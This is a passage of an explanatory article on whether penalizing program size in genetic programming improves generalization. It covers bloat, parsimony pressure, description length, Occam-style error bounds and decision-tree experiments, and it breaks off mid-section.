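# Does penalizing program size make evolved programs generalize better?

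## Evolved programs, code growth and penalties on size

Genetic programming produces computer programs by artificial selection. A computer generates a population of random programs, runs each one on a set of examples, and scores it by how close its outputs are to the desired ones. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which the computer builds by recombining and altering the parents' code. The cycle repeats until a program scores well enough or time runs out. The computer scientist John Koza described the method at length in a 1992 book, and engineers have since used it to fit formulas to measurements and to design antennas, lenses and circuits.

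Programs evolved this way tend to grow during a run, often becoming far longer than the task requires. Practitioners therefore penalize size, which saves computer time and yields programs that a person might be able to read. Many have also expected shorter programs to work better on inputs outside the examples. The same expectation appears in arguments about neural networks and about what training in general favours. Evolved programs are convenient for testing it, because anyone can measure a program's size and change the penalty on it.

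### A run with four programs

In *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) work through a run small enough to follow by hand. The aim is to find a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Each candidate is an expression tree, with functions such as + and × at the internal nodes and either the variable x or a constant at each leaf. A program's size is its number of nodes, so the simplest tree for x + 1 has size three, with one node each for +, x and 1.

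A fitness case is one input with its desired output. The example has 21, with x running from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. A program's score is the sum of its absolute errors over all the cases, so lower is better. The four random programs in the first generation compute x + 1 (total error 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), the constant 2 (17.98) and x (28.7).

Selection is random, but better programs are more likely to be chosen and poor ones keep some chance. Here x + 1 is selected and copied unchanged into the second generation. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen subtree with a new random one. In this run it changes the constant 2 to 1, which reduces the error to 11.0. Crossover replaces a subtree of one parent with a copy of a subtree from another. One crossover in the example produces x again. The other starts from x² + 1, in the form 1 + x × x, and replaces the first x with a copy of x + 1. The child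 is 1 + (x + 1) × x, which equals x² + x + 1. It has seven nodes and no error, and the run stops.

For real runs, Poli and colleagues advise a population of at least 500, give ten to fifty generations as typical, and say that crossover traditionally produces 90% of child programs. Selection is usually by tournament, which draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent.

A program can score perfectly on all 21 fitness cases and still be wrong at other points. For example, the product (x + 1.0)(x + 0.9)…(x − 1.0) is zero at every fitness case, because one of its factors is zero there. Adding this product to the winning program gives a program of about 90 nodes with the same perfect score, but at x = 2 the longer program returns roughly 731,000, where the right answer is 7.

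For this reason researchers hold back a test set, examples that play no part in evolution, and use it to measure generalization, or correct performance on inputs the run did not use. Overfitting occurs when performance improves on the training examples but stays the same or worsens on unseen ones. If the experimenter also uses the test set to choose among evolved programs, the test results overstate generalization, so *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) recommends a three-way split, with a separate validation set for that choice. The practice of holding back data spread slowly. In 2008 Poli and colleagues still advised readers with little data to use all of it to compute fitness, and thought overfitting could be controlled in other ways.

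### Growth without gain

Bloat is growth in program size during evolution without a matching gain in fitness. Some growth is necessary, since the random programs at the start are usually too small to solve anything. But from the early 1990s, researchers repeatedly saw average size stay roughly level for a number of generations, then climb fast while fitness hardly changed.

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let programs grow without a size limit for up to 100,000 generations. The task was the six-input multiplexer, a Boolean function in which two of the input bits determine which of the other four becomes the output. A table of 64 lines, one for each possible input, would describe this function completely, but some of the evolved programs exceeded a hundred million nodes. The whole population sometimes computed the same function for tens or even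 hundreds of generations at a time. The results also suggested that bloat has a limit.

Much of this bulk is ineffective code, which one can remove without changing the program's output on any input. Many authors call it introns, after the stretches of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein. Even the four-program run contains some. Its tree for x + 1 is (x + 1) − 0, in which two of the five nodes do nothing, and its tree for x is x × (−1 − (−2)), or x times one. In larger programs, ineffective code may sit in a branch whose condition can never hold, or in a big subtree that the program multiplies by zero.

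Researchers have no single accepted theory of why bloat happens. One explanation is that crossover usually damages a good program, but if much of the program is ineffective, the cut is more likely to fall where it does no harm, and the child keeps its parent's fitness. Another is that ineffective code tends to lie low in the tree in small subtrees, so a child that loses one of these subtrees and receives one of ordinary size is as fit as its parent and slightly bigger. A third is that above a certain size, the share of programs with a given fitness barely changes, and long programs vastly outnumber short ones, so a search that has stopped improving drifts towards longer programs. The most recent of the explanations that Poli and colleagues review is that crossover produces many tiny programs while leaving the average size unchanged. Selection discards the tiny programs because they solve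 nothing, so the average size of the remaining programs rises.

All four could operate at once. None of them depends on noisy data or on memorizing particular examples, and each would still operate when the fitness cases cover every possible input and overfitting is impossible. Bloat alone is therefore poor evidence that a program has overfitted.

### Putting a price on size

Parsimony pressure is any rule that makes smaller programs more likely to be parents or survivors. The rules differ in how much accuracy they sacrifice for a smaller program. For example, if program A has 12 nodes and makes 2 errors on the fitness cases, while program B has 60 nodes and makes none, some rules can favor A and others B.

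The crudest rule is a hard limit. In Koza's early work, a copy of a parent replaced any child deeper than 17 levels. Parents close to the limit produce more oversized children, so they get copied more often and the population fills with programs close to the limit. Poli and colleagues suggest giving the oversized child a fitness of zero instead, or trying the crossover again. They would set the limit by estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%. A limit of 50 nodes would exclude B regardless of its accuracy.

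A weighted penalty adds size to the score. Where lower scores are better, the quantity to minimize is

errors + c × size,

and the constant c is the parsimony coefficient. At c = 0.01, A scores 2.12 and B scores 0.60, so B wins. At c = 0.05, A scores 2.60 and B scores 3.00, and A wins. The order flips at c = 2/48, or about 0.042, where the 48 extra nodes of B cost exactly as much as the 2 errors of A.

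The coefficient sets how many errors each node counts for, and the problem usually gives no basis for choosing it. If it is too low, the programs still bloat, and if it is too high, the population collapses into very small programs that do nothing useful. A value that suits the early generations can also fail later, because once all the programs have about the same fitness, differences in size dominate selection (Panait and Luke, 2004, *Alternative Bloat Control Methods*).

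Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, found a way to calculate the coefficient afresh in every generation, by asking which value would keep the average program size where it is. The derivation is short. Suppose that higher fitness is better and that a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness f. Suppose also that crossover treats the two parents alike, in which case it leaves the expected average size unchanged, and only selection can move it. In a population of N programs with sizes ℓ and mean fitness f̄, the expected mean size of the next generation is the sum of ℓ × f over all programs, divided by N × f̄. Subtracting the present mean size gives

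expected change in mean size = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄.

This is a case of Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection shifts the average of a trait. If larger programs are on the whole fitter, the average grows. Now replace f with the penalized fitness f − cℓ. The covariance becomes Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ), which is zero when

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ).

In a population of four programs with 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes and fitness 4, 6, 7 and 7, the covariance of size and fitness is 12.5 and the mean fitness is 6. Without a penalty, the average size should rise from 25 to about 27.1. The variance of size is 125, so c is 12.5/125, or 0.1. Subtracting c times size from each fitness gives 3, 4, 4 and 3, and the expected average size stays at 25.

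The ratio in the formula is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so the penalty removes the part of fitness that varies linearly with size and leaves the rest. In a population of only A and B, the ratio is 2/48, the break-even rate, and the two programs tie. On the six-input multiplexer, the method kept the average size close to its starting value for 500 generations, and a variant made the average follow a sine wave. The method controls the average size but does not search for the smallest adequate program. If smaller programs happen to be fitter, c turns negative and the rule rewards length.

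Luke and Panait (2002), in *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure*, compare programs by fitness and use size only to break ties, so they need no exchange rate between the two. Under this rule, B beats A however many nodes B has, and loses only to a shorter program that also makes no errors. Ties are common when fitness is a count of errors, but rare when it is a sum of decimal fractions, as in formula fitting, so the rule has very little effect there. Sorting programs into a few classes of similar fitness and treating all programs in a class as tied fixes this. The rule is still in use. De Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Lexi2*, combined it with a selection method that takes the fitness cases one at a time, and got smaller programs on four problems with no loss of fitness.

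Tarpeian selection, which Poli proposed in 2003, assigns zero fitness to a random share of the programs that are longer than average. It does this before running them, which saves time. If the average is between 12 and 60 nodes and the share is 30%, B has a 30% chance of being eliminated in each generation, however accurate it is, and A has none. *Tarpeian Bloat Control and Generalization Accuracy* (2005) tests the conjecture that limiting growth in this way might also act as an Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two adequate explanations is better.

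Selection can also treat error and size as separate objectives. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both survive, but B would dominate a program with no errors and 75 nodes. However, a one-node program that gets almost everything wrong may also survive, because no program is smaller, and populations tend to collect at that end of the range. Panait and Luke counter this by deciding some of the comparisons on fitness alone. They also tried leaving size out of the choice of parents altogether. In one scheme, new programs wait in a queue before they join the population, and larger programs wait longer. In another, larger programs are more likely to be replaced by new ones.

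### Counting in bits

Another approach derives the exchange rate from a calculation instead of leaving it to the experimenter. The description length of a program together with its data is

L(program) + L(data given program),

where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the program, and the second is the number needed to state the data once the program is known. Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist, proposed in 1978 that the best model of some data is the one that makes this sum smallest. It may help to picture a sender and a receiver who both have the list of inputs. To convey the outputs, the sender transmits the program and then a list of corrections for the cases that it gets wrong.

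Suppose that A and B use a set of eight symbols, so each node takes 3 bits. (If every function takes a fixed number of arguments, the string of symbols specifies the tree without brackets.) A then takes 36 bits and B takes 180. Suppose also that there are 100 fitness cases with yes-or-no answers. A gets 2 of them wrong, and identifying which 2 takes about 12 bits, since there are 4,950 possible pairs. B needs no corrections. Ignoring the few bits that state the number of errors, the totals are 48 bits for A and 180 for B. A has a much lower total, but the lexicographic rule and the weighted penalty at c = 0.01 both choose B.

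More data can reverse this. With 10,000 fitness cases and A still wrong on 2% of them, the corrections alone would take about 1,400 bits, and B would easily have the shorter total. This measure favors extra nodes when they save more bits of correction than they take to encode. The experimenter no longer sets the relative weight of size and error directly but still chooses the encoding, and a different set of symbols or way of recording errors gives different lengths.

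### What a penalty might buy

Everyone agrees that smaller programs take less computation. Poli and colleagues estimate the running time of a project as the product of the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of fitness cases, so halving the average size roughly halves the running time. The disagreement is over whether penalties on size also improve generalization or only save computation and make the result easier to read.

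There are two reasons to think that penalizing size helps generalization. A long program has room to store peculiarities of individual fitness cases, as the 90-node formula does with its 21 factors, and a theorem discussed in the next section bounds the risk of trusting a short program that fits. In their survey, Dabhi and Chaudhary list better generalization among the advantages of bloat control, because generalization tends to fall as programs grow. Yet the survey also reports a finding that bloat and overfitting are independent, and that curing one need not cure the other. It does not reconcile the two statements.

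Ineffective code accounts for part of the difficulty. Multiplying the long product in the 90-node formula by zero makes that product ineffective, and the program becomes two nodes longer but correct for every x. The penalty applies to a program's text, while test error depends on its behaviour, the function from inputs to outputs that it computes. Removing ineffective code by definition leaves the output unchanged on every input, including those in the test set, so it cannot change the test error. If a penalty only removed such code from the final program, the second hypothesis would be true.

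The argument does not cover all code that goes unused during fitness testing. A branch that runs only when x exceeds 1.5 never runs on the example's 21 fitness cases, but it is not ineffective in the sense used here, and deleting it could raise or lower the test error. Removing ineffective code after the run cannot change the program's function, but a penalty that removes it during the run may lead evolution to a different function, because ineffective code can shield a program from harmful crossover.

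Much of the research on bloat control was not designed to study generalization, so it cannot be used to decide between the hypotheses. Panait and Luke, for example, count one method as better than another if its trees are significantly smaller and its fitness is not significantly worse. That standard is sensible for saving computation, but fitness here is the score that guided the evolution, and it does not measure how programs perform on unseen inputs.

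A more telling experiment would run the same system many times on the same training data, with and without the penalty, tune the penalty's strength on validation data, and compare errors on a test set. The experimenter would also strip the ineffective code from the programs that evolved without a penalty. If these then turn out as small as the penalized programs and do as well on the test set, the penalty has made the programs more economical but no better at generalizing. If the penalized programs have lower test error, the first hypothesis gains support, but the experimenter should check training error before crediting simplicity. Small programs run faster, so under a fixed time limit the penalized runs get through more generations and may have found a better fit. Reduced overfitting would appear as lower test error with equal or higher training error. Even then, the improvement might come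 from fitting the training data less closely, which stopping an unpenalized run early also does, so the comparison should include unpenalized runs stopped at the same training error.

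## Occam's razor as a theorem, and decision trees as a test of it

In *Occam's razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved the theorem behind the preference for short programs. They showed that any method that can quickly find a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with its observations learns in a technical sense due to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Given enough examples, it will probably return a hypothesis that is approximately correct. The core of the proof is a bound on error that takes a few lines to derive and applies to anything that can be written in bits, including evolved programs.

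### The bound

Suppose each example is an independent draw from a fixed source, and later cases come from the same source. A program's true error is the probability that it gets a new draw wrong.

A program whose true error is more than ε gets one example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A bad program can therefore fit all the examples by luck, but the chance shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

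A search has many programs to choose from, and any of them might be the lucky one. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that some bad L-bit program fits every example is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

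So with probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that fits all m examples has a true error no higher than this bound, regardless of how the search found the program.

For example, if programs use 16 symbols, each node takes 4 bits and a 20-node program takes 80. At δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 58.5. With 1,000 examples, the true error is at most 5.8%. With 100 examples, the limit is 58%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task. A 200-node program takes 800 bits, and its limit with 1,000 examples is about 56%. Lowering that to 5.8% would take roughly 9,500 examples.

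This calculation assumes that L is fixed in advance, but evolution produces programs of many sizes. The same formula holds for all programs at once, each with its own L, as long as no program's code is the beginning of another's. Expression trees meet this condition when every function takes a fixed number of arguments. The condition ensures that the values of 2^(−L), summed over all programs, come to at most one, so we can allot each program a share δ × 2^(−L) of the permitted failure probability.

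Programs that make mistakes on the training examples need a different inequality, which gives

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The margin for an 80-bit program with 1,000 examples is now 17 percentage points. Choosing the program that minimizes the right-hand side amounts to parsimony pressure, with the theorem determining how much a larger program must reduce error to be chosen over a smaller one.

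### What the proof uses

The proof uses length only to count candidates. Before seeing the data, the experimenter must fix either a short enough list of candidates or a set of weights that sum to at most one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who published an argument of this kind in 1978, added that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". Any other set of the same number of hypotheses would have given the same result.

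So one can prove the same bound for long programs. Suppose an experimenter assigns the 80-bit codes to 2^80 programs of a thousand nodes each, chosen by some rule before the data arrive. If one of these fits 1,000 examples, its true error is at most 5.8%, the same as for the 20-node programs. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) uses this point to argue against treating the theorem as a proof of Occam's razor. Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2018) proves a parallel theorem for an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which selects from small sets of complex hypotheses. A reply, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, concedes that key passages in the original papers and in textbooks could easily lead readers to think the mathematics justifies the razor.

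A program's size also depends on the language it is written in. If the language had a single symbol for the whole 21-factor product in the previous section's 90-node formula, that formula would have only nine nodes. The theorem still holds with such a symbol, provided the experimenter adds it before looking at the examples. Otherwise the list of candidates would depend on the data, and the sum over 2^L programs would no longer cover everything the experimenter might have chosen.

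The bound also would not apply at x = 2, where that formula is badly wrong, because the bound covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, which all lay between −1 and 1.

### No free lunch, and two razors

Other theorems appear to support the opposite conclusion. In 1994 Cullen Schaffer proved a conservation law for learning, which states that no method of generalizing beats any other on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible tasks. For example, five yes-or-no inputs have 32 combinations. If 20 of them serve as training examples, there are 4,096 possible ways to label the other 12, and each of the 12 is labeled "yes" in exactly half of them. If all 4,096 are equally likely, every program that fits the training data has an expected error of 50% on the other 12 combinations, whatever its length.

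The conservation law and the Occam bound are compatible. If 1,000 different inputs had random labels, the chance that any 80-bit program would fit them all is at most one in 2^920, so a short program that fits is strong evidence that the labels are not random. But the bound doesn't guarantee that such a program exists for a given task, or show which language would make it short.

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first is that, of two models with the same generalization error, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that, of two models with the same training error, the simpler is preferable because it will probably have lower generalization error. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but the argument that a size penalty improves generalization depends on the second. Domingos rejected the second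 as a general truth, partly because of results like Schaffer's, which show that for every domain where the simpler model is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate.

Schaffer had reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Overfitting avoidance as bias* (1993), using decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature of a case at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Pruning a tree removes branches, which usually lowers training accuracy somewhat. According to the summary in *Exploring the Decision Forest* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1994), methods that avoid overfitting by preferring simpler trees improved performance on some distributions of tasks and worsened it on others. Pruning assumes that a simpler tree will do better on the task, which is not always true.

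None of this settles whether the razor works on the tasks people actually set. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, points out that those tasks are not a random sample of all possible tasks, because people setting up a learning problem choose inputs they expect to be relevant to the answer. The razor could be a poor rule over all conceivable tasks and still be a good one for medical records or credit applications.

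### A qualified defence

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg accepts most of these objections but argues that a form of Occam's razor survives them. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) applies simplicity to whole classes of hypotheses rather than ranking individual ones. It measures a class's simplicity by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension depends on which functions the class contains, not on how they are written. Even a class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. The sine curves sin(αx) are an example, because a suitable α can reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

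A central theorem of the field is that the hypothesis with the lowest training error reliably performs almost as well as the best in its class if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed grows with the dimension. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants this guarantee should express what they already know about the problem as a class that is as simple as that knowledge allows. This limit on simplicity is essential because the simplest class has only one member and leaves nothing to learn.

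Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, extends the argument to penalties. The user arranges many classes in a sequence, gives each a weight, and picks the hypothesis that minimizes training error plus a penalty, which is larger for classes with higher VC dimension and smaller for classes with more weight. The resulting guarantee holds whether or not the best hypothesis lies in a simple class, though it is weaker when that hypothesis lies far down the sequence. Sterkenburg therefore regards the preference for simplicity as a sound strategy that doesn't require believing the world is simple. However, Sterkenburg acknowledges that no theorem rules out a method that gets similar guarantees without trading fit for simplicity. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for checking, might be such a method.

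For evolved programs, this defence supports limiting the candidates in advance, but it gives no reason to think node count is the best way to do so. A cap of 20 nodes set before a run leaves at most 2^80 functions, so the class has a VC dimension of at most 80 and counts as simple in Sterkenburg's sense. Any other list of 2^80 functions would count as equally simple.

### A bound for evolved formulas

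Counting programs works only when there are finitely many of each length. Symbolic regression, the fitting of formulas to data, breaks this condition, because a formula may contain constants that can take any real value. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, deal with it by charging separately for the structure of the tree and for the constants in it. With high probability, for every formula within the limits,

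true error ≤ training error + C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(ln|T|/m) + C₃√(ln(1/δ)/m).

Here s is the maximum number of nodes, |T| is the number of tree structures that the size and depth limits allow, and B is the largest value a formula may output. R limits the size of the constants, and G is the fastest rate at which an output can change as the constants change. The paper doesn't give values for the three Cs, which are fixed numbers, so we can't compute a percentage from this bound as we can for the 80-bit program.

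The term with |T| accounts for the choice of structure. Since ln|T| grows roughly in proportion to the size limit s, this term grows roughly with the square root of s. A depth limit of D reduces it, because the number of tree shapes then grows like (4cos²(π/(D+2)))^s instead of 4^s. The base is 2 for a depth of 2 but 3.89 for a depth of 17, the limit in Koza's early work, so that limit hardly tightens the bound.

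The term with G is the penalty for fitting constants, and node count can be a poor guide to its size. Nomura and colleagues contrast exp(exp(cx)), which has five nodes when written as a tree, with sin(cx) + dx, which has eight. At x = 2 and c = 1, a small change in c changes the exponential formula's output by about 24,000 times that amount, while the corresponding rate for the sine formula never reaches 3. A penalty on nodes alone would favor the exponential formula, even though it is far more sensitive to its constant.

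Nomura and colleagues interpret parsimony pressure as a way to reduce the structural term, but they call the penalty a proxy. Strictly, only a hard limit reduces this term, because a penalty that just makes large trees less likely leaves |T| unchanged. They also say that the bound rests on worst-case measures and may be conservative. The paper has no experiments comparing the bound with the error of evolved formulas.

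### A ceiling does not rank programs

The 56% figure for a 200-node program is an upper limit on its error, which may actually be zero. If most of the 200 nodes have no effect and a 20-node version would behave the same way, the limit falls to 5.8%, because the bound also applies to the shorter version. Deleting the surplus code would reveal this lower limit without improving the program.

Different valid bounds can also rank the same programs differently. In the previous section, program A took 36 bits and got 2% of the cases wrong, while B took 180 bits and made no errors. With 10,000 cases, the square-root formula limits A's error to 5.7% and B's to 8.0%, which favors A. The tighter formula for programs without errors limits B's error to 1.3%, which favors B.

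Program length doesn't affect the error bound when the program is tested on fresh data. If the 200-node program gets 100 held-out examples right, and nobody used them to choose it, the bound has to cover only one candidate and the L term disappears. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound on its error rate is then ln(20)/100, or 3.0%. The Occam bound is most useful when no examples can be spared for testing.

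Showing that a size penalty helps requires comparing the errors that programs actually make with and without it. Decision trees were convenient for this in the 1990s because their size is easy to count and, on small problems, a computer can list every tree that fits the training data.

### Every tree that fits

Murphy and Pazzani's main task had five yes-or-no features, and the right answer was "yes" if X, Y and Z were all true or if A and B were both true. The smallest correct decision tree has eight tests. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 of the 32 possible cases at random for training, used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that classified all 20 correctly, and measured the trees' errors on the other 12. They excluded only trees with a test that didn't separate any cases and trees that kept splitting cases that were already all in one class.

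Average error rose steadily as trees grew from 7 tests to 16, as the razor would predict. But trees with 5 tests were on average more accurate than trees with 4, and trees with 7 were more accurate than trees with 6. Error also fell among the very largest trees.

Unrepresentative training sets might have produced this pattern, so Murphy and Pazzani discarded the trials with unusual proportions of positive cases or feature values, which left 69 trials. The four-test trees were still worse than the five-test ones. The pattern also held when they ensured that the training set included examples for every leaf of a correct tree, and when they trained on 31 cases and tested on the remaining one. That last result is partly a matter of logic, because no tree with fewer than eight tests can be correct on all 32 cases, so one that fits 31 must get the 32nd wrong.

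They then used 1,000 trials to ask which tree a learner should choose. When two fitting trees were picked at random, the smaller was more often the more accurate. The smallest tree also tended to be more accurate than a tree larger by any fixed number of tests, except in rare extreme cases. But letting the chosen size vary with the minimum size worked better. When the smallest fitting tree had six tests, a random eight-test tree was more accurate with probability 0.56 and equally accurate with probability 0.21. In 599 of the 1,000 trials, the size most likely to give the best accuracy was larger than the minimum.

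Nobody could have used that rule without already knowing the task. On two easier tasks, where the answer depended on a single feature or on two features together, the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a real data set about landing the space shuttle, error rose with tree size. Webb reports that in Murphy's later work, a preference for small or complex trees did well when it matched the complexity of the tree that best described the target.

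Murphy and Pazzani say that these findings do not contradict the Occam bound. A tree with four tests and five leaves takes about 25 bits to state, using a symbol for each feature and class. With 20 examples, the bound on its error rate is slightly above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend simpler hypotheses to a learner with no knowledge of the task. Their experiment undermines the stronger belief that the smallest tree that fits the training data is the best choice on average.

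### Larger trees with lower error

Webb tried to refute the razor on real data. He took decision trees learned by C4.5, a widely used program, and added branches without changing how the trees classified any training example. If simpler classifiers tend to generalize better than more complex ones with identical training performance, the added branches should have made the trees less accurate on new data.

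Webb's procedure added the branches in regions where a leaf had no training examples. In his illustration, a tree labels everything with A ≤ 5 as positive because of three positive examples, all with low values of B. All five examples with B > 5 are negative. No example has both A ≤ 5 and B > 5, so the tree labels that corner positive by default. The procedure scores each label with the formula (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is the number of those in the class. Positive scores 4/5 and negative scores 6/7, so the procedure adds a split and labels the corner negative. It assumes that similar cases tend to belong to the same class and does not consider the tree's length.

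Webb ran the comparison on 13 data sets, mostly medical, splitting each at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. C4.5 produces an unpruned and a pruned tree, and Webb added branches to both, increasing the number of nodes by about half in most cases. Mean accuracy on the test data rose on 12 of the 13 data sets for both pruned and unpruned trees. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant gain and two a significant loss. Both losses were on the hypothyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%.

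The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points. The significance tests also treat the 100 splits of a data set as separate evidence although they reuse the same cases, which makes the results look firmer than they are. The consistent direction is harder to dismiss. Webb's figures for three of the data sets, averaged over the 100 splits, also allow a comparison with pruning:

| Data set | Unpruned | Unpruned, enlarged | Pruned | Pruned, enlarged |
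|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 164.8 nodes, 70.2% | 238.8 nodes, 71.3% | 112.0 nodes, 72.2% | 163.9 nodes, 72.8% |
| Credit rating | 117.6 nodes, 82.2% | 177.9 nodes, 83.0% | 51.2 nodes, 84.1% | 78.4 nodes, 84.6% |
| Cleveland heart disease | 66.7 nodes, 72.8% | 100.2 nodes, 74.4% | 44.6 nodes, 74.1% | 68.3 nodes, 74.8% |

On the diabetes data, pruning removed about a third of the nodes and raised accuracy by two points. Adding different nodes to the pruned tree then raised accuracy further, producing a tree almost exactly as large as the unpruned one and 2.6 points more accurate. Both removing and adding nodes improved accuracy, so the number of nodes cannot be what determined it. Webb draws a similarly limited conclusion, without opposing pruning or recommending complexity for its own sake.

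In genetic programming, a size penalty could work as pruning does in decision trees, by removing code that fits chance patterns in the training data. It could also remove code that handles rare or unseen cases well, since such code doesn't improve the program's score on the training examples and is penalized as much per node as any other code.

### Bits instead of nodes

Needham and Dowe (2001), in *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction*, objected that these experiments used the wrong measure of simplicity. They proposed replacing node count with message length, in effect the description length of the tree and its data, and reported empirical support for that form of the razor.

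The two measures can differ considerably. In the code described in Monash University's *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, the sender has to state which attribute each fork tests. With three attributes available, this takes log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, for the first fork. A fork below it needs one bit, because testing a discrete attribute twice on the same path isn't useful, and the next one down needs none. All three forks would add the same amount to a node count.

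The number of bits needed to encode the data also varies, even among trees that make no training errors. A leaf with one positive example is weaker evidence than a leaf with 17, and a code can reflect this by estimating the class probabilities as the examples arrive. Under one standard scheme for two classes, encoding n examples of the same class at a leaf takes log₂(n + 1) bits. Two trees with four pure leaves each have the same node count, but encoding 20 examples takes 10.3 bits if the tree divides them evenly among its leaves and 7.2 bits if it divides them 17, 1, 1 and 1.

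This is a reasonable answer to Murphy and Pazzani, who counted only tests and leaves and paths, but less clearly one to Webb, who had considered message length five years earlier. The added branches make the tree longer to state without shortening the statement of the training data, since they don't change how the tree classifies it. By the usual codes, Webb's more accurate trees therefore have longer messages. A defender could adopt a code that gives such branches short descriptions, but would have to justify it with knowledge about the data, such as the assumption that similar cases belong together. The trees' better accuracy would then be due mostly to that assumption and little to brevity.

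### How many candidates the search tried

Domingos offered another explanation of why simplicity so often seems to help. A learner that considers complex models usually considers more models, and the more it tries, the more likely one is to fit by luck. On this view, overfitting is caused by the number of hypotheses tested, not by complexity itself. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos therefore estimates a hypothesis's error from the search steps that led to it, and reports that two versions of this approach significantly improved the accuracy of a rule learner. Domingos accepts that, as a result, the same hypothesis has a different expected error depending on how the learner arrived at it.

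The derivation of the Occam bound makes the idea plausible. It multiplies the chance of a lucky fit by the number of candidates, and 2^L is the number of possible candidates. For k programs chosen in advance, the bound on true error is (ln k + ln(1/δ))/m. If one of 500 random programs in the first generation of a run fitted 1,000 examples, its true error would be at most 0.9% at δ = 0.05, even if it had 200 nodes.

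The limit is harder to apply to later generations. A run of 50 generations tests 25,000 programs, and if the experimenter had listed them all beforehand, the limit would be 1.3%. But evolution breeds each generation from the programs that scored well on these same examples, so different examples would have led to different candidates. The count must therefore include every program the run might have tried, which is somewhere between 25,000 and the total number of programs the language can express.

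In *An experimental test of Occam's razor in classification* (2011), Jan Zahálka and Filip Železný used polynomial classifiers on 30 data sets to test Domingos's conjecture that overfitting depends on the number of models tested, not the complexity of the one selected. The results supported the conjecture at the 5% significance level, but Zahálka and Železný found it difficult to separate the two factors.

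The same difficulty arises with evolved programs. A size penalty narrows the range of programs a run can reach, which should reduce overfitting on Domingos's account. It also lets a run with a fixed time limit test more programs, which should increase overfitting. But a run with a bloated population may test very few distinct functions, as happened in Langdon's long runs. If an experiment reports only the size of the final program, readers cannot distinguish these effects.

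## Description length as fitness: evolved decision trees and neural networks

In 1993 Kenneth Kinnear evolved sorting programs and found that, among those that succeeded on their fitness cases, the smaller ones were more often general, meaning that they also sorted lists not used during evolution. Kinnear then added inverse size to the fitness, alongside correctness, and the programs became smaller and much more general. In 2009 David R. White reported reproducing the work without difficulty.

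The correlation between size and generality would, by itself, be weak evidence that penalizing size helps. Kinnear tried several sets of building blocks, and sorting was harder with the less powerful ones. A powerful building block, such as one that swaps two items if they are out of order, could make programs both shorter and more general, even if shortness did not cause generality. Programs that handle each awkward list separately could also produce the correlation, because they are long and fail on new lists. A penalty helps with these only if it steers evolution towards a general loop, and it might instead produce short programs that sort nothing. Adding size to the fitness measure tests the penalty directly, though sorting is a favorable case because the data contain no noise and a correct program can be a short loop.

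In *Generality Versus Size in Genetic Programming*, Rosca (1996) analyzed programs that control the player in Pac-Man, and treated size both as something selection controls and as something that affects how efficiently evolution searches. Rosca also compared ordinary genetic programming with a version that has subroutines. Subroutines complicate any measure of size, because a program can call one ten times while its text contains the code once.

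### Trees and their exceptions

Iba, de Garis and Sato (1994), in *Genetic Programming Using a Minimum Description Length Principle*, replaced limits on nodes and depth with description length, the number of bits needed to encode the program and its errors. They wanted to save computer time, and they began with decision trees.

J. Ross Quinlan and Ronald Rivest had published a suitable code for decision trees in 1989. It goes through the tree from the root. One bit marks each node as a fork or a leaf, and further bits specify the feature that a fork tests or the class that a leaf assigns. The code records errors as exceptions, giving their number at each leaf and then identifying which of the leaf's examples they are.

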